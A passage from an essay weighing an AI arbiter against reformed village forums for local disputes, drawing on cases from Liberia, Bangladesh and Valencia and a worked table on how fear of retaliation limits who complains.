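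The arbiter would be less useful when people refuse to comply. Two Liberian villages disputed a palm oil plantation on the land between them. Traditional leaders, then a district official, then a court gave conflicting decisions, and neither village obeyed any of them. Armed men from each village attacked the other, and when a youth leader disappeared, his village accused its rival of cannibalism. A single arbiter could have spared them the conflicting decisions if both villages had agreed beforehand to accept its ruling. Without that agreement, they would have ignored its ruling too.

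Fear does its damage before a judge hears anything. Suppose that powerful neighbours wrong 100 people in a district each year, but only 40 dare to complain. The local forum decides 60% of their cases correctly, and the losing side obeys 80% of the time:

| | People who complain | Correct rulings | Rulings obeyed | People who get a remedy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Forum as it is | 40 | 60% | 80% | 19 |
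| Perfect arbiter | 40 | 100% | 80% | 32 |
| Same forum, less fear | 80 | 60% | 80% | 38 |
| Perfect arbiter, less fear | 80 | 100% | 80% | 64 |

With these figures, a perfect judge helps 13 more people, while doubling the number who dare to complain helps 19 more. An honest arbiter may also lead more people to complain, since some keep quiet only because they expect to lose. But it would do little for a tenant who expects to be forced out of his home after winning his case.

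Sensors would help with some of these wrongs because nobody would have to complain. If a flow meter shows that the largest landowner took an extra hour of water, the arbiter can open a case without naming any farmer as his accuser. It can't do this for a labourer who is paid less than his employer promised, since only the two of them may know, and it can't award the missing wages without telling the employer who is owed them.

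Protection from retaliation has to come from people or institutions with some power over the employer, such as neighbours who would refuse to work for him, the police, or a court that would fine him. An AI could report retaliation to them. To punish the employer directly, it would need powers over people's property, which would make a biased or hijacked arbiter much more dangerous.

### The forum a village could have

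Villages can improve their forums, so comparing an ideal arbiter with a shalish run by the landlord's friends unfairly favors the arbiter. Villages can exclude judges who have ties to the parties, as Valencia excludes the syndic of the litigants' own canal. They can let each side choose some of the judges, as Bangladesh's village courts do. They can also write down decisions so that a loser can show them to someone else. Bangladeshi councils reserve three of their twelve seats for women, and a village could do the same for its judges. It could also pay a paralegal to help anyone who wants to take a case elsewhere.

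None of these trials tested the whole package, so it would also be unfair to assume that reform would work. In Bangladesh, a reform did what its designers planned and still left most disputes where they were. Training isn't cheap, and the Liberian programme cost about $14,000 per town, or $100 for each person trained. Hartman and colleagues suggest looking for cheaper ways to teach the same skills, including information technology. An AI coach on people's phones could be one such way, and it might improve a local forum without judging any cases.

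The comparison should also use an arbiter that the village could realistically get. If a council chair decided which disputes to send to it, he could hold back those involving his allies. If the landlord's son looked after the sensors, the records could favour the landlord. A village controlled by a few people could end up with an arbiter they also controlled, and its reputation for fairness would make its rulings harder to question. To avoid this, people would need a way to reach the arbiter without going through local leaders, and an outside body would have to check its equipment.

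The choice depends on what is wrong with the existing forum. Where the judges are honest and the parties roughly equal, as they seem to be in Valencia, there is little capture for the arbiter to correct. If the judges are honest but overworked, an AI that prepared cases or handled simple ones could help without replacing them. The case for the arbiter is strongest where one family controls the forum and people can safely use an alternative. If the family would punish anyone who used it, protecting those people is more urgent than improving the verdicts.

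To find out which of these a village has, researchers would have to talk to people who never bring a case. In the Bangladeshi survey, 23% of households had been in a dispute during the previous two years, and 14% had at least one still unresolved. Those figures leave out a labourer who doesn't call his unpaid wages a dispute because he has never dared to mention them. An interviewer would have to ask him about them directly and in private.
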